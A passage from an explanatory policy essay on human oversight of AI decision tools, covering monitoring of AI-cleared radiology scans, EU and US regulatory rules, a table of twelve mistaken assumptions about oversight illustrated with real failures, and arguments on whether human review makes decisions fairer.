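Monitoring therefore has to cover the scans that the system clears. Shojaei and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of these scans, and that urologists and pathologists report later findings that conflict with the AI's answer. The hospital would log each output, its confidence score, the software version, and any override and the reason for it. If several cleared patients turned out to have serious cancer, the hospital should report the cluster as a suspected serious incident. The manufacturer might then tell hospitals to stop automatically clearing one type of scan until it had fixed the fault.

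A single hospital would learn very little from a random sample. Shojaei and colleagues cite a 12.5% cut in radiologists' work from this kind of sorting. Suppose the system therefore clears 125 of a hospital's 1,000 scans a year, and 2% of the cleared patients have serious cancer. A radiologist who read one cleared scan in ten would find a missed cancer about once every four years, even if she recognised every cancer in the scans she read. Hospitals would have to combine their results or read a much larger share of the cleared scans.

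The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for this purpose. By the time a missed cancer is discovered, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months might be unable to find out which software version cleared the scan.

Shojaei and colleagues argue that human review of every scan would defeat the purpose of the system. They consider selective review reasonable when the AI clears scans about as accurately as expert radiologists. Removing the reviewer therefore requires monitoring, because a hospital that does not measure missed cancers cannot know whether the AI is still that accurate.

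### American rules on devices and discrimination

US law can treat human review as a reason to regulate software less. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and are not meant to rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The exemption depends on clinicians checking recommendations when they can, but the experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that they will. Exempt software also falls outside the device-monitoring rules that might reveal clinicians' mistakes.

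When software counts as a device, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. The agency can also order manufacturers to study particular devices after release. Incident reports are a poor substitute for measuring sensitivity, because they depend on someone realising that the software contributed to the harm.

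A separate rule, issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, prohibits healthcare organisations that receive federal funds from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients' care. These tools include paper scoring charts as well as AI. As issued, the rule requires the organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

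A hospital could comply with this duty to search and still miss a serious disparity. The health-cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, so a search for tools that use race would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would have to compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score to discover the problem.

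### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS briefing lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight, and illustrates most of them with a real failure:

| Assumption | Why it can be wrong |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will pass unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
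| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI suggested wrong grades |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool's predictions of reoffending |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Advisers on the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm could not change how the regulator used it |
| People and machines work better together | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override software that pushed the plane's nose down |
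| Reviewers have the means to override | Polish employment advisers had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Reviewers can make up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM Watson's unsafe cancer advice |
| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in using a tool that predicts domestic violence |
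| Reviewers are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television on her phone before a fatal crash in 2018 |
| Reviewers want to reduce the risk | Australian officials had targets for how many welfare debt notices they issued |

The examples show that each assumption can fail, but they don't show how often. Some of the failures also had causes other than poor oversight. Boeing, for instance, had designed the faulty software on the 737 MAX and given pilots too little training on it, though better pilots might have saved the flights.

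The AI Act addresses some of these failures better than others. Article 26 covers training and authority directly. Article 14 requires systems to reach deployers in a form that lets overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement may achieve little by itself, since the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment seems to have made no difference. Neither article deals with incentives such as the Australian targets, which gave officials a reason not to look for mistakes.

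### Whether human review makes decisions fairer

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*, examine three arguments that human oversight makes AI decisions fairer. The first is that people may correct an AI's bias. The second is that people, unlike an AI, can be held responsible for a decision. The third is that people can show empathy, as when a teacher learns that a student is doing badly because she has to care for her siblings. The Court of Justice has also linked human intervention to fairness, in the SCHUFA case and in a case about screening airline passengers.

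Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these aims. They criticise how the Act divides duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of rules on how organisations should run oversight and for how long. They also warn that explanations can make people rely on an AI too much. Even so, they think a human safeguard seems preferable from a regulator's point of view.

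The first argument depends on how reviewers decide. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County kept a tool from widening a racial gap, while judges in Kentucky widened one by overriding the same recommendation more often for Black defendants. If a law requires human review but doesn't require anyone to measure the reviewers' decisions, regulators cannot know which effect the review will have.

The argument from responsibility works only if the responsible person could have prevented the error. Otherwise, as Green objects, reviewers take the blame for a system that other people chose.

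The argument from empathy is the strongest of the three because it doesn't depend on people being more accurate than the AI on average. The student's circumstances matter even if the AI marked her work correctly, and she may reasonably want to explain them to someone who can change the result. But reviewers may be more willing to make exceptions for people like themselves. A school that gives teachers this discretion should record the exceptions they grant and refuse, and compare them between groups.
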